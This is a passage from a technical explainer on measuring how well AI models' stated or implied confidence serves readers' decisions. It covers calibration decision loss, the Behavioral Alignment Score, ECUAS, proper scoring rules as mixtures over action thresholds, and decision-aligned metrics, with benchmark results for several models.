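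| Threshold t | Trusting the forecasts | Using recalibrated forecasts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A reader with t = 0.5 acts on the second group and declines the first, as she would if she knew the true rates. A reader with t = 0.7 declines both groups because 0.6 is below her threshold, so she misses the second group, where 80% of the claims are true. A reader with t = 0.3 makes the opposite mistake and acts on the first group, where only 20% of the claims are true.

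A reader can lose more on other decisions. Suppose she can bet that a claim is true, bet that it is false, or take a sure payment of slightly more than 0.6, and a winning bet pays 1. The forecasts imply that either bet wins at most 60% of the time, so she takes the payment. If she knew the true rates, she would bet and win 80% of the time. Trusting the forecasts therefore loses her almost 0.2 per claim. No decision with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose more than 0.2 on these forecasts, so the CDL is 0.2, which in this case equals the ECE.

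### How the loss compares with ECE

In general, Hu and Wu show that

ECE² ≤ CDL ≤ 2 × ECE.

An ECE of 0.1 therefore means that the largest loss across all decisions is between 0.01 and 0.2. Gopalan and Hu give an example near each end of this range. For the high end, suppose every forecast is 0.5 and 60% of the claims are true. A reader who earns 1 for a correct guess expects to earn the same from guessing "true" or "false", so a tiny bonus for "false" would make her choose it every time. She is then right 40% of the time instead of 60%, so she loses about 0.2.

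For the low end, suppose the forecasts are spread evenly from 0.1 to 1 and each is 0.1 too high. A reader with threshold t acts wrongly only when the forecast is between t and t + 0.1, which happens in about a ninth of cases. Even then, the true probability is close to her threshold, so she loses little by acting, and the CDL is only about 0.01.

The same average error is thus more harmful when many claims share one confidence level. Hedges in ordinary words could have this problem, since a text that marks most of its claims "probably" leaves a reader with nearly the same belief about all of them. If that belief differs from the rate at which the claims are true, any reader whose decision threshold falls between the two will make the wrong decision on all of those claims.

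The inequality also helps interpret the earlier results on TriviaQA, if "the reader's top answer is right" is treated as the claim. The model trained for factuality left its simulated reader with a confidence of 1 in every answer, but only 63.3% were right. Its CDL is 0.367, the same as its ECE. To lose nearly this much, a reader would need a choice between acting, which pays 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and a safe option that pays just under 1. She would act every time and earn 0.633 on average.

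The model trained on readers' forecasts had an ECE of 0.108, so its CDL is at most 0.216. If that ECE is accurate, this model's largest loss on any decision is smaller than the factuality-trained model's. Sorting forecasts into groups can understate the ECE, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a group cancel out. On BioASQ, the biomedical questions, the same model's ECE was 0.342, so its CDL is only guaranteed to be at most 0.684.

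The calibration term of the Brier score is likewise the loss from miscalibration when the payoff is 1 − (q − y)², where q is the forecast and y is the outcome. In the example with forecasts of 0.4 and 0.6, it equals 0.2² = 0.04. Hu and Wu prove that no single decision has a loss that always equals ECE.

### Calibrated texts can suit different readers

If a text has a CDL of zero, no reader loses by trusting it, but the text may still not be useful. For example, two calibrated texts might each make 100 claims, 80 of them true. Readers of the first assign a probability of 0.9 to 50 claims and 0.7 to the other 50. Readers of the second assign 0.85 to 80 claims and 0.6 to the other 20.

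A reader with t = 0.87 gets an average payoff of 0.12 per claim from the first text by acting on the more confident half. She gets nothing from the second text because no claim reaches her threshold. A reader with t = 0.65 acts on every claim in the first text and earns an average of 0.43. With the second text, she can skip the 20 weakest claims and earn 0.46. The two readers therefore have reason to prefer different texts, but CDL cannot rank the texts because it is zero for both.

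CDL can rise even when a text improves. In the earlier example with one true and one false claim, a tiny change in beliefs raised the exact ECE from 0 to almost one half. The same change raises CDL by about as much, although every reader decides at least as well as before. CDL rises because the new beliefs separate the two claims perfectly, and it measures how much a reader loses by taking those beliefs at face value.

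Calibration on average can also hide poor calibration for some people. Gopalan and Hu describe a model that predicts disease risk well across a population but is miscalibrated for a few patients with a particular medical history. A stricter property, multicalibration, requires calibration within each of many subgroups. For AI answers, the subgroups might be topics or types of user. A model could be well calibrated on common questions but mislead people who ask about rare diseases.

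### Differences within a confidence level

Even when beliefs are perfectly calibrated, claims that readers believe equally strongly may have very different chances of being true. Suppose a model leaves readers with a belief of 0.7 in each of 100 claims about people's lives. Half are about famous people, and 90% of those are true. The other half are about obscure people, and 50% of those are true. Overall, 70% are true, so the beliefs are calibrated and the CDL is zero.

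A reader with t = 0.8 acts on none of the 100 claims, but would have gained an average of 0.5 per claim by acting on those about famous people. A reader with t = 0.6 acts on all 100 and loses an average of 0.25 per claim on those about obscure people. Neither can do better using only the belief of 0.7. They would need to notice which people are famous, or the text would need different wording for the two sorts of claim.

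Statisticians call the penalty for these hidden differences grouping loss. Under the Brier score, it is the average squared distance between each claim's own chance of being true and the share of true claims in its group, which here is 0.2² = 0.04. A text that left readers with beliefs of 0.9 and 0.5 would have an expected Brier score of 0.17 instead of 0.21.

Grouping loss is harder to measure than calibration because outcomes show only whether each claim was true, not how likely it was. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, introduces ways to estimate grouping loss and the extra decision risk it causes. The paper reports substantial grouping loss in language models answering questions, though less in larger models and in those trained to follow instructions. The estimates can also identify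 kinds of question on which a model is consistently overconfident or underconfident. In one application, a system that passed the answers with the highest estimated decision risk to a stronger model was more accurate and cheaper than competing methods.

### Estimating the worst case

CDL is difficult to estimate because it is a maximum over all decisions and all ways of recalibrating. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, show that in general no finite sample is large enough. For example, a sample might contain 1,000 claims, half of them true, with 1,000 slightly different beliefs, all close to 0.5. The beliefs might be well calibrated, with the outcomes a matter of chance. It is also possible that the later decimal places of each belief fully determine whether the claim is true, and a reader who knew the pattern could then earn far more.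 Since each belief occurs only once, the data look the same in both cases.

The researchers solve this problem by limiting how beliefs can be recalibrated. If a higher belief must never receive a lower corrected value, a finite sample is enough and efficient methods exist. This limit suits human readers. Someone who has learned that a chatbot exaggerates may treat "90%" as 0.7 but is unlikely to trust it less than "80%". Requiring instead that similar beliefs receive similar corrections does not solve the problem, though it sounds just as reasonable.

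Pool Adjacent Violators, a common recalibration method, follows this ordering rule. It sorts the claims by belief and calculates the share that are true at each level. Wherever a level has a lower share than the one below it, the method merges the two and uses their combined share, repeating until the share never falls as belief rises. Gopalan and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the result is nearly as good for every decision as the best rule-following correction for that decision. One correction can therefore serve readers with different thresholds.

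The difficulty is smaller for texts that produce only a few distinct beliefs. If readers round to the nearest 10%, there are 11 possible beliefs, and a large test can include many claims for each one. Hu and Wu show that a computer can then calculate the sample's CDL efficiently.

### Risk-averse readers

Many people would give up some average gain to avoid a large loss. For a single decision, the loss function L can account for this, because it can be any function of the action and the outcome. If losing £1,000 feels more than twice as bad to a reader as losing £500, L can reflect that, and the only effect may be a higher action threshold.

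The guarantees are weaker for someone who cares about the combined outcome of several decisions. Suppose a reader acts on ten claims and believes each one at 0.9. If the claims come from independent sources, the chance that all ten are false is one in ten billion. If they all come from one source that is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the chance is one in ten. Her beliefs are calibrated in both cases, and she should expect one false claim on average. But if she can tolerate one mistake and not ten, she also needs to know whether the claims share a source, which she can't work out from the ten probabilities.

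## Averaging payoffs over readers with different stakes

Calibration Decision Loss scores a set of beliefs by the decision where trusting them does the most harm. A writer with many readers may care more about how those readers do on average, but rarely knows their action thresholds. Two metrics from 2026 therefore average the payoff of acting or not acting over a range of thresholds. Both apply to numbers, such as the confidence a model prints beside its answer, so using them on prose takes extra steps.

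### The Behavioral Alignment Score

The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS; Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) is the average payoff across readers when all action thresholds between 0 and 1 are equally common. A reader with threshold t acts if the model's stated confidence s is at least t. The payoffs are the same as in the earlier example of 100 claims.

Only readers with thresholds up to s act, so only they contribute to the average. If the answer is right, each of them gains 1, and the score is

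∫₀ˢ 1 dt = s.

If the answer is wrong, each loses t/(1 − t), which equals 1/(1 − t) − 1. The score is then

∫₀ˢ −t/(1 − t) dt = s + ln(1 − s).

An answer with a stated confidence of 0.95 scores 0.95 if it is right and −2.05 if it is wrong. A model's BAS is its mean score over all its answers. It cannot exceed 1 but has no lower limit.

To see why truthful confidence is best, let p be the probability that the answer is right. The expected score is

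ps + (1 − p)[s + ln(1 − s)] = s + (1 − p) ln(1 − s).

The slope of the expected score with respect to s is 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − s), which is positive when s is below p and negative when s is above p, so the score is highest only at s = p. (If p is 1, it keeps rising as s approaches 1.) Overstating the confidence leads some readers with thresholds above p to act, and they lose on average. Understating it stops some readers from acting who would have gained on average. This applies at each threshold separately, so the weights need not be equal. Wu and colleagues prove the same result for any weighting that gives some weight to every threshold.

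With truthful confidence, the expected score is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is never below zero. A negative BAS means that readers who took the stated confidence at face value did worse on average than if they had ignored the model.

In the 100-claim example, the flat text has a BAS of 0.351, the uniformly hedged text 0.478 and the selectively hedged text 0.504. The gap between the first two comes entirely from the 15% of readers with thresholds between 0.8 and 0.95, who lose about 0.85 per claim on average by acting on the flat text.

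### A cost for rejecting an answer

*ECUASn* (Estienne, Ernst and colleagues, May 2026) counts costs instead of payoffs. ECUAS stands for the expected cost of an uncertainty-augmented system, one that gives a confidence with each answer. Accepting a right answer costs 0, accepting a wrong one costs 1, and rejecting either costs γ, which might be the time it takes to look something up.

As with the earlier loss β for saying "I don't know", the action threshold is t = 1 − γ. If looking something up is 0.15 times as bad as a mistake, a user should accept answers with a confidence of 0.85 or more. The decision is the same as in BAS on a different scale:

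payoff = 1 − cost/γ.

This gives 1 for an accepted right answer, 0 for a rejected answer and 1 − 1/γ, or −t/(1 − t), for an accepted wrong one.

Since γ varies between users, Estienne and colleagues average the cost over all values of γ, with weights proportional to γⁿ⁻¹. The person running the evaluation chooses n. Setting n = 1 weights all rejection costs equally, while n = 0 puts more weight on small ones, where rejecting is cheap compared with making a mistake. For open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers has no practical limit, the cost of one answer is

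- (1 − s) − e · ln(1 − s) if n = 0;
- (1 − s)ⁿ⁺¹ + e · [(n + 1)/n] · [1 − (1 − s)ⁿ] if n is above 0.

Here e is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, and lower values are better. As n grows, ECUAS approaches the plain error rate, because nearly all the weight goes to users for whom rejecting is almost as bad as a mistake. These users accept almost everything, so the stated confidence hardly affects the score. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. Multiple-choice questions need a slightly different formula, because the most likely of K options cannot have a probability below 1/K.

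The cost function also determines what the confidence should refer to. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.4 to the reply "Paris" and 0.4 to "It was Paris". Someone deciding whether to accept the answer needs the probability that its meaning is right, which is 0.8. Estienne and colleagues explain why confidence worked better in earlier experiments when it covered all the phrasings of an answer.

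### The trouble with scoring only the order

Before these metrics, the usual way to evaluate answers and confidence together without fixing a rejection cost was the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. To compute it, one accepts answers from most to least confident and plots risk against coverage at each point. Coverage is the share of all answers accepted so far, and risk is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. A lower AURC is better.

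Estienne and colleagues object that AURC depends only on the order of the confidence values, not on whether they are true probabilities. Suppose the selectively hedged text left readers with beliefs of 0.99 and 0.95 instead of 0.9 and 0.7. The claims would keep the same order, so AURC would not change. But BAS would fall from 0.504 to 0.290, below the flat text's score, because readers with high thresholds would act on claims that are too risky for them.

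The researchers compared the metrics on 455 TriviaQA questions after checking the answers by hand. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, they obtained confidence in three ways:

| Source of confidence | Error rate | AURC | ECUAS, n = 0 | ECUAS, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's exact wording | 0.064 | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 |
| Probability of "true" when asked if the answer is right | 0.064 | 0.031 | 0.449 | 0.117 |
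| A number the model states | 0.059 | 0.016 | 0.503 | 0.113 |

AURC barely distinguishes the first method from the third. With n = 0, the stated numbers have more than twice the loss of the wording probabilities, but with n = 1 their loss is slightly lower. A few wrong answers with near-certain confidence would produce this pattern, because the loss for such answers has no upper limit when n = 0.

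AURC still suits some users. A company with thousands of past answers and outcomes can find the best cutoff by trial, and then only the order of the confidence scores matters. Estienne and colleagues accept that their metrics may be the wrong choice in that case. Someone asking a chatbot a single question about a medicine has no such record, so she has to rely on the score itself.

### One formula for two metrics and a training reward

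BAS and ECUAS are more closely related than their names suggest. With n = 0, the formula for open-ended answers gives

1 − ECUAS = s + e · ln(1 − s).

This is s for a right answer and s + ln(1 − s) for a wrong one, which is exactly BAS.

With n = 1, the cost is (1 − s)² + 2se. For a right answer (e = 0), this is (1 − s)², the answer's Brier score. For a wrong answer (e = 1), it is (1 − s)² + 2s = 1 + s², which is the Brier score plus 1. Averaged over many answers, ECUAS with n = 1 is therefore the Brier score plus the error rate. In the published TriviaQA results, ECUAS matches this sum to within 0.001 for all 12 combinations of model and confidence method.

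The same expression appears in RLCR, Damani and colleagues' training method, in which the reward is correctness minus the Brier score. The reward is 1 − (1 − s)² for a right answer and −s² for a wrong one. Both rewards equal 1 minus the ECUAS cost with n = 1, so RLCR in effect trains a model to maximise an average payoff to its users.

The three scores differ only in their threshold weighting. On the payoff scale, 1 − ECUAS weights each threshold by (n + 1)(1 − t)ⁿ. That is 1 everywhere for BAS and 2(1 − t) for the RLCR reward, which favours readers with low thresholds. Integration confirms the second case: from 0 to s, 2(1 − t) gives 2s − s², or 1 − (1 − s)², for a right answer, and −2t gives −s² for a wrong one. Wu and colleagues also propose weights of 2t and 3t² for safety-critical uses, which favour readers with high thresholds. For the three texts, the results are:

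| Text | RLCR reward, weight 2(1 − t) | BAS, weight 1 | Weighted BAS, weight 2t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.618 | 0.351 | 0.084 |
| Uniformly hedged | 0.640 | 0.478 | 0.316 |
| Selectively hedged | 0.650 | 0.504 | 0.359 |

The order is the same in each column, but the flat text falls further behind as high thresholds get more weight. Wu and colleagues tried their alternative weights on DeepSeek-R1, Grok-3 and GPT-4o. Changing the weights did not change the models' order on any of three tests, although GPT-4o's score on competition mathematics dropped from −5.06 with equal weights to −13.61 with 3t².

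BAS could also serve as a training reward. Although it contains a logarithm, it does not share the log score's flaw of rewarding absurd answers given with zero confidence. An answer with an even chance of being right and an honest confidence of 0.5 has an expected score of 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5, or about 0.15, while the absurd answer scores 0. The expected score for an honest answer always rises with its chance of being right, so switching to a worse answer never raises it.

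Damani and colleagues tested the RLCR reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. They used 20,000 HotpotQA questions and removed none, one or both of the paragraphs needed for each answer, so that the model would often lack information. They also tested it on six unfamiliar question sets. Each cell below lists accuracy, the Brier score and the average reward, which is accuracy minus the Brier score.

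| Training | HotpotQA | Six other sets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7%, 0.53, −0.13 | 53.3%, 0.41, 0.12 |
| Rewarded for correctness only | 63.0%, 0.37, 0.26 | 53.9%, 0.46, 0.08 |
| Correctness only, with a second model trained to rate confidence | 63.0%, 0.22, 0.41 | 53.9%, 0.27, 0.27 |
| RLCR | 62.1%, 0.21, 0.41 | 56.2%, 0.21, 0.35 |

On HotpotQA, RLCR does about as well as adding a second model and takes less compute to run. It does better on the other question sets, where training for correctness alone left users slightly worse off than no training because the model became more confident without becoming much more accurate.

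### Results for twelve models

Wu and colleagues used BAS to test twelve models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. Newer systems have since overtaken them. They asked each model to give an answer together with its confidence in that answer. The questions came from SimpleQA (short factual questions), MedQA (multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams) and the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

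BAS depends on a model's accuracy as well as the quality of its confidence. For comparison, the last column below shows the score a model would get if it gave its overall accuracy, p, as its confidence in every answer, which is p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

| Test | Model | Accuracy | BAS | BAS with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 29.9% | −0.48 | 0.05 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4o (2024) | 21.4% | −1.30 | 0.02 |
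| SimpleQA | GPT-4o mini (2024) | 8.9% | −3.86 | 0.00 |
| MedQA | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 92.1% | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| MedQA | GPT-4o (2024) | 91.3% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| AIME | GPT-4o (2024) | 11.7% | −5.06 | 0.01 |
| AIME | GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 75.0% | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| AIME | Grok-3 Mini (2025) | 85.0% | 0.48 | 0.57 |

All twelve models had a positive BAS on MedQA and a negative BAS on SimpleQA, where scores ranged from −0.48 for DeepSeek-R1 to −3.86 for GPT-4o mini. (An appendix gives GPT-4o's SimpleQA score as −1.11 instead of −1.30.) The effect of GPT-4o's confidence depended heavily on the subject. It did readers no harm on medical questions but would have been very harmful on competition mathematics, where most of its answers were wrong and it expressed high confidence in many of them.

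GPT-oss-120b scored higher than Grok-3 Mini on AIME despite solving fewer problems, because its confidence better indicated which answers were right. But with only 60 problems, the uncertainty in both scores is larger than the gap between them.

Wu and colleagues treat a stated confidence of 100% as 99.99%, because a wrong answer with full confidence would otherwise score minus infinity. Such an answer scores −8.21 with this limit and would score −5.91 with a limit of 99.9%. The choice of limit therefore affects how negative the worst scores are, but it could change GPT-4o's AIME score by only about 2 at most, which is not enough to make it positive.

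BAS can separate models that score similarly on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had nearly the same ECE (0.68 and 0.69) and AURC (0.75 and 0.74), but Llama's BAS was −2.97 and Mistral's was −1.26. Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 1. The ordinary log score also penalizes such mistakes heavily, and Wu and colleagues found that the two scores were highly correlated across models and tests.

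BAS can disagree with the log and Brier scores when a model is underconfident. For example, suppose a model gives one right and one wrong answer, both with a stated confidence of 0.999. If both confidences change to 0.001, the log and Brier scores stay the same, but BAS rises from −2.45 to almost zero because readers hardly ever act on the answers and so gain or lose almost nothing. Today's models are much more often overconfident than underconfident, so this difference seldom affects their ranking.

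How the models were asked for their confidence made a large difference. When the researchers asked for three candidate answers with a probability for each, and kept the most likely one, BAS on SimpleQA improved for all five models tested. Llama 3.3 rose from −2.97 to −0.25 and GPT-4o mini from −3.86 to −0.42, with little change in accuracy. Listing alternatives may lower a model's confidence in its first answer. Asking the model to reflect on its answer in a second step had mixed results, and Grok-3 Mini got slightly worse.

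The researchers also recalibrated the stated confidence with isotonic regression, the order-preserving correction that Pool Adjacent Violators computes. They fitted it on 1,000 SimpleQA questions and tested it on another 1,000. ECE, which had ranged from 0.61 to 0.89, fell to 0.06 or less, and BAS rose to between 0 and 0.03 for all five models. For GPT-oss-120b, 50 questions were enough to reach a BAS of about zero.

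Readers would also score zero by ignoring the answers, so the recalibrated confidence did little more than stop them from losing. Llama 3.3 ended at 0.024, while a constant confidence equal to its 19.4% accuracy would have scored about 0.020. Its stated confidence had very little resolution for recalibration to preserve, meaning that it barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Whether models act on their own confidence

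BAS assumes that someone compares the stated confidence with a threshold. A model could also make that comparison itself and decline to answer when the stakes are too high. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this with a framework called RiskEval in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, that a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost λ points and abstaining earned 0. They varied λ up to 100. The best policy is to answer only when confidence is at least λ/(1 + λ), which is 0.91 for a penalty of 10 and 0.99 for 100.

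The models hardly responded to the penalty. Their stated confidence stayed about the same, as it should, because the penalty doesn't affect whether an answer is right. But they also kept answering almost every question. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields, GPT-5-nano's decisions to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 19% of the time when the penalty was 10 or more. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference.

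Wang and colleagues then calculated what each model would have scored if a simple rule had decided whether to answer by comparing the model's stated confidence with the threshold. They divided the scores by 1 + λ so that the largest penalties would not dominate the results. On the same exam, at penalties of 10 or more, the rule raised GPT-5-nano's score from −0.69 to −0.004 and GPT-5-mini's from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, so abstaining on every question would have done better. The rule can also hurt an underconfident model. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-5-nano was nearly always right but its confidence averaged 81%, and the rule slightly lowered its score.

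Some older models did respond to penalties, but not enough. *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, a paper submitted to ICLR 2026, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on graduate-level science questions. Refusals generally rose with the penalty. But even when a right answer scored zero and a wrong one lost a point, so that answering could never raise the score, one model refused only 42% of the questions, and the other two refused 6% and 7%.

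The same models did far better when the question was a pure gamble about which of four boxes held a prize, refusing at least 93% of the time under the same scoring. An expected-value calculation appeared in only 4 of 100 samples of their reasoning about the science questions, compared with 95 of 100 for the gamble. In one case, a model declined to answer at 95% confidence because a mistake would lose 8 points, although answering had an expected gain of 0.55 points. The models could do the arithmetic but usually did not use it while working on a science problem. Splitting the task into separate steps for answering, estimating confidence and deciding whether to answer improved their choices.

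A confidence figure is therefore more useful to a reader with her own stakes than a model's decision about whether to answer, because she can compare the figure with her threshold.

### From printed numbers to prose

All the results above come from scoring numbers that a model prints or that researchers extract from its internal probabilities. To score prose, an evaluator has to pick out the claims, check whether each is true, and find out what probability readers give it after reading the text. The lexicons, simulated readers and human ratings described earlier can supply these probabilities, each of which then replaces s.

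If readers disagree, each reader's belief should be scored separately before the scores are averaged, because the score of the average belief can be too high. Suppose readers take "probably" to mean 0.7 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.15 and the Beta distribution used earlier. For a true claim, disagreement doesn't change the average BAS, since the average belief is still 0.7. For a false claim, the average falls from about −0.50 to −0.66, because readers with higher beliefs lose far more points than readers with lower beliefs gain. Under the Brier score, disagreement worsens the average by the same amount whether the claim is true or false.

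BAS is also very sensitive to how much confidence the evaluator assumes readers place in unhedged statements. A false, unhedged sentence might leave a reader with a confidence of 0.95, 0.99 or 1. The Brier scores would differ little, at 0.90, 0.98 and 1.00, but the BAS values would be −2.05, −3.62 and −8.21, using Wu and colleagues' limit for the last. The data on readers' beliefs are least reliable for these statements, because both Band and colleagues and Yeh and colleagues set their confidence largely by rule. Under BAS, the choice of rule could decide which of two models scores better.

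Evaluators must also decide how to score missing answers. If a paragraph gives no answer and the reader therefore does not act, BAS scores it 0. Band and colleagues counted such a paragraph as a wrong answer with full confidence, which would score −8.21 under BAS.

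## Which decision each metric takes for granted

The definitions of BAS and ECUAS specify how much weight to give readers with different action thresholds. The Brier and log scores also weight these readers, and a short calculation gives the weights, although no threshold appears in their formulas.

### Proper scores as averages over thresholds

Suppose a reader with action threshold t loses 1 − t when she fails to act on a true claim and t when she acts on a false one. As before, she should act when the claim's probability p is at least t. Only the units differ, since the two losses here add up to 1, whereas BAS fixes the gain from a right answer at 1.

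If the text leaves readers with belief q, those with thresholds above q miss the claim when it is true, and the rest act on it when it is false. With a weight w(t) on each threshold, their total loss is

- ∫ from q to 1 of (1 − t) w(t) dt for a true claim;
- ∫ from 0 to q of t w(t) dt for a false one.

Any such total is a proper score, and under mild conditions every proper score can be written as such a total. Mark Schervish published a general version of this second result in 1989. *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification* (Buja, Stuetzle and Shen, 2005) describes every proper score for a yes-or-no outcome as a mixture of such losses.

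The proof is short for smooth scores. Let L₁(q) be the loss on a true claim and L₀(q) the loss on a false one. A proper score has its lowest expected loss at q = p, so the slope there is zero:

p L₁′(p) + (1 − p) L₀′(p) = 0.

This holds for every p, so −L₁′(t)/(1 − t) and L₀′(t)/t are always equal. Their shared value is the weight w(t). Integrating L₁′ and L₀′ gives the two formulas above, up to constants. The slope of the expected loss at any belief q is then (q − p) w(q). The weight can't be negative, because moving q away from p would then lower the expected loss.

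The weight a score gives to threshold t is therefore the slope of its loss on a false claim at q = t, divided by t. The Brier loss is q², with slope 2t, so its weight is 2 at every threshold. The log loss is −ln(1 − q), with slope 1/(1 − t), so its weight is 1/(t(1 − t)). BAS, with its sign reversed, is −q − ln(1 − q) on a false claim, with slope t/(1 − t), so its weight is 1/(1 − t). Accuracy depends only on whether q is above one half, so all its weight is at t = 0.5.

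The last two columns of this table show how much each loss grows when a belief moves further from the truth.

| Score | Weight at threshold t | False claim, belief rises from 0.9 to 0.99 | True claim, belief falls from 0.1 to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | All at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier | 2 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Log | 1/(t(1 − t)) | 2.30 | 2.30 |
| BAS | 1/(1 − t) | 2.21 | 0.09 |

BAS counts payoffs equally at every threshold t, but in the units used here that amounts to a weight of 1/(1 − t), which rises with t. A reader with t = 0.99 who acts on a false claim loses 99 in the units of BAS but only 0.99 in the units used here, so BAS counts her loss 100 times over. The range from 0.9 to 0.99 has as much weight in BAS as the whole range from 0 to 0.9, which is why BAS penalizes overconfidence so heavily. The log score's weight is 1/(1 − t) + 1/t, the BAS weight plus its mirror image, so it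 penalizes excessive doubt as heavily as overconfidence.

*Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026), a paper on estimating whether AI agents have solved a task, reports large negative BAS values for two common methods: asking the model for its confidence and sampling repeated answers. The values were negative because both methods gave near-maximal confidence to failed attempts. One wrong answer in 100 with a confidence of 0.9999 lowers the average BAS by 0.082 but adds at most 0.01 to ECE.

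### Decision-alignment

Many metrics are not proper scores, so the formula for w(t) does not apply to them. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more general test. It takes a family of decisions, such as whether to act at each threshold, and checks whether any weighting of that family would rank predictions as the metric does.

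Let M(f) be the metric's value for a set of beliefs f, with lower values better. Let U_t(f) be the average payoff to readers with threshold t who act on those beliefs. The metric is decision-aligned with the family if there is a weighting π, which the researchers call a prior, and a strictly increasing function h such that

h(M(f)) = −∫ U_t(f) π(t) dt

for every f. The weighting has to be the same whatever the outcomes turn out to be, but h may change with them. A metric can therefore pass without being equal to the average loss, as long as it puts predictions in the same order.

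Schneider and colleagues prove that a metric is decision-aligned if and only if a better value always means a higher average payoff and a tie always means equal average payoffs. A decision-aligned metric meets both conditions because an increasing function never changes an order. The proof of the converse uses a function h, where h(m) is the average loss of any beliefs whose metric value is m. The condition on ties ensures that h(m) is the same whichever of those beliefs one picks, and the condition on order makes h increasing.

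The comparison requires beliefs about the same claims. If two AI texts make different claims, the evaluator can compare them this way only by asking both sets of readers the same questions, as Band and colleagues did.

### Why ECE and ranking metrics fail the test

When readers decide claim by claim, their average payoff is a sum with one term for each claim, so whether changing one belief helps them does not depend on their beliefs about the other claims. Any decision-aligned metric must have this property too, but ECE does not.

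Suppose four claims, three of them true, are grouped together because readers' beliefs in them all lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Rewording the text raises belief in one true claim from 0.72 to 0.78. This can only help, because readers with thresholds between those values now act on a true claim. If the other three beliefs are 0.73, the group's average moves from 0.7275 to 0.7425, closer to the true share of 0.75, and the calibration error falls from 0.0225 to 0.0075. If the other three are 0.77, the average moves from 0.7575 to 0.7725, and the error rises from 0.0075 to 0.0225. No weighting of thresholds could produce both results, because the rewording changes the same decisions in both cases.

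AUROC and AURC fail too, because they depend only on the order of the beliefs, which can stay the same when a belief crosses a reader's threshold. ECE still bounds how much any reader can lose by trusting a text, but it can't reliably show which of two texts gives readers higher payoffs, even on average.

The argument applies only to decisions that readers make one claim at a time. A journalist with time to check three leads will pick the three she finds most believable, so the value of her belief about each lead depends on her beliefs about the others. Schneider and colleagues call this top-k selection and measure it by the share of the k selected items that are true. None of the seven common metrics they examine, including the Brier and log scores, is decision-aligned with it. For example, if every lead is false, the journalist gains nothing regardless of what she believes, but her Brier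 score is much worse if she gives every lead a probability of 0.75 rather than 0.25.

The analysis also covers forecasts of quantities, such as tomorrow's wind power, where the forecaster gives a mean and a variance. The user either relies on the mean and incurs the squared error as a loss, or abstains and incurs a fixed loss λ. The log score is decision-aligned with these choices only if λ and the variance each stay above some minimum. It then weights users in proportion to 1/λ², so most of the weight falls on those who lose very little by abstaining. Mean squared error corresponds to a user who never abstains.

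### A better score and a worse decision

Even a decision-aligned metric can rank texts in the wrong order for a particular reader. Suppose two perfectly calibrated texts make the same 100 claims, of which 80 are true. After reading the first text, readers assign a probability of 0.9 to 80 claims, of which 72 are true, and 0.4 to the other 20, of which 8 are true. After reading the second, they assign 0.95 to 40 claims, of which 38 are true, and 0.7 to the other 60, of which 42 are true.

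| Measure | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.120 | 0.145 |
| Log score (higher is better) | −0.39 | −0.45 |
| BAS (higher is better) | 0.554 | 0.523 |
| Mean payoff, t = 0.5 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Mean payoff, t = 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Mean payoff, t = 0.9 | 0 | 0.20 |

The first text does better on all three scores, but a reader with t = 0.9 should prefer the second. With the first text she acts on 80 claims, gaining 72 and losing 8 × 9 = 72, for a net gain of zero. With the second she acts on 40, gaining 38 and losing 2 × 9 = 18, for a net gain of 20, or an average of 0.20 over all 100 claims.

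Readers with thresholds up to 0.4 act on every claim, so the two texts are worth the same to them. The first text is better for thresholds between 0.4 and 0.85, mainly because it identifies the 20 weakest claims. The second is better between 0.85 and 0.95, because it identifies 40 claims that are nearly certain. The scores favour the first text because it is better over a much wider range of thresholds, but the second is more useful to someone who needs to be nearly certain, such as a person deciding whether to take a medicine.

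### Prior-weighted utility metrics

Schneider and colleagues suggest choosing the weighting deliberately. An evaluator picks a family of decisions and a plausible prior over its stakes, then averages the losses. The result, which they call a prior-weighted utility metric, is proper and, by construction, decision-aligned.

For yes-or-no decisions, they weight thresholds by a Beta distribution with parameters 2 and 10, from a family that Buja and colleagues had proposed for this purpose. The distribution peaks at a threshold of 0.1, and 90% of its weight lies between 0.033 and 0.364. Missing a true case is about 29 times as bad as a false alarm at the lower of those two thresholds and 1.7 times as bad at the upper, which suits medical screening.

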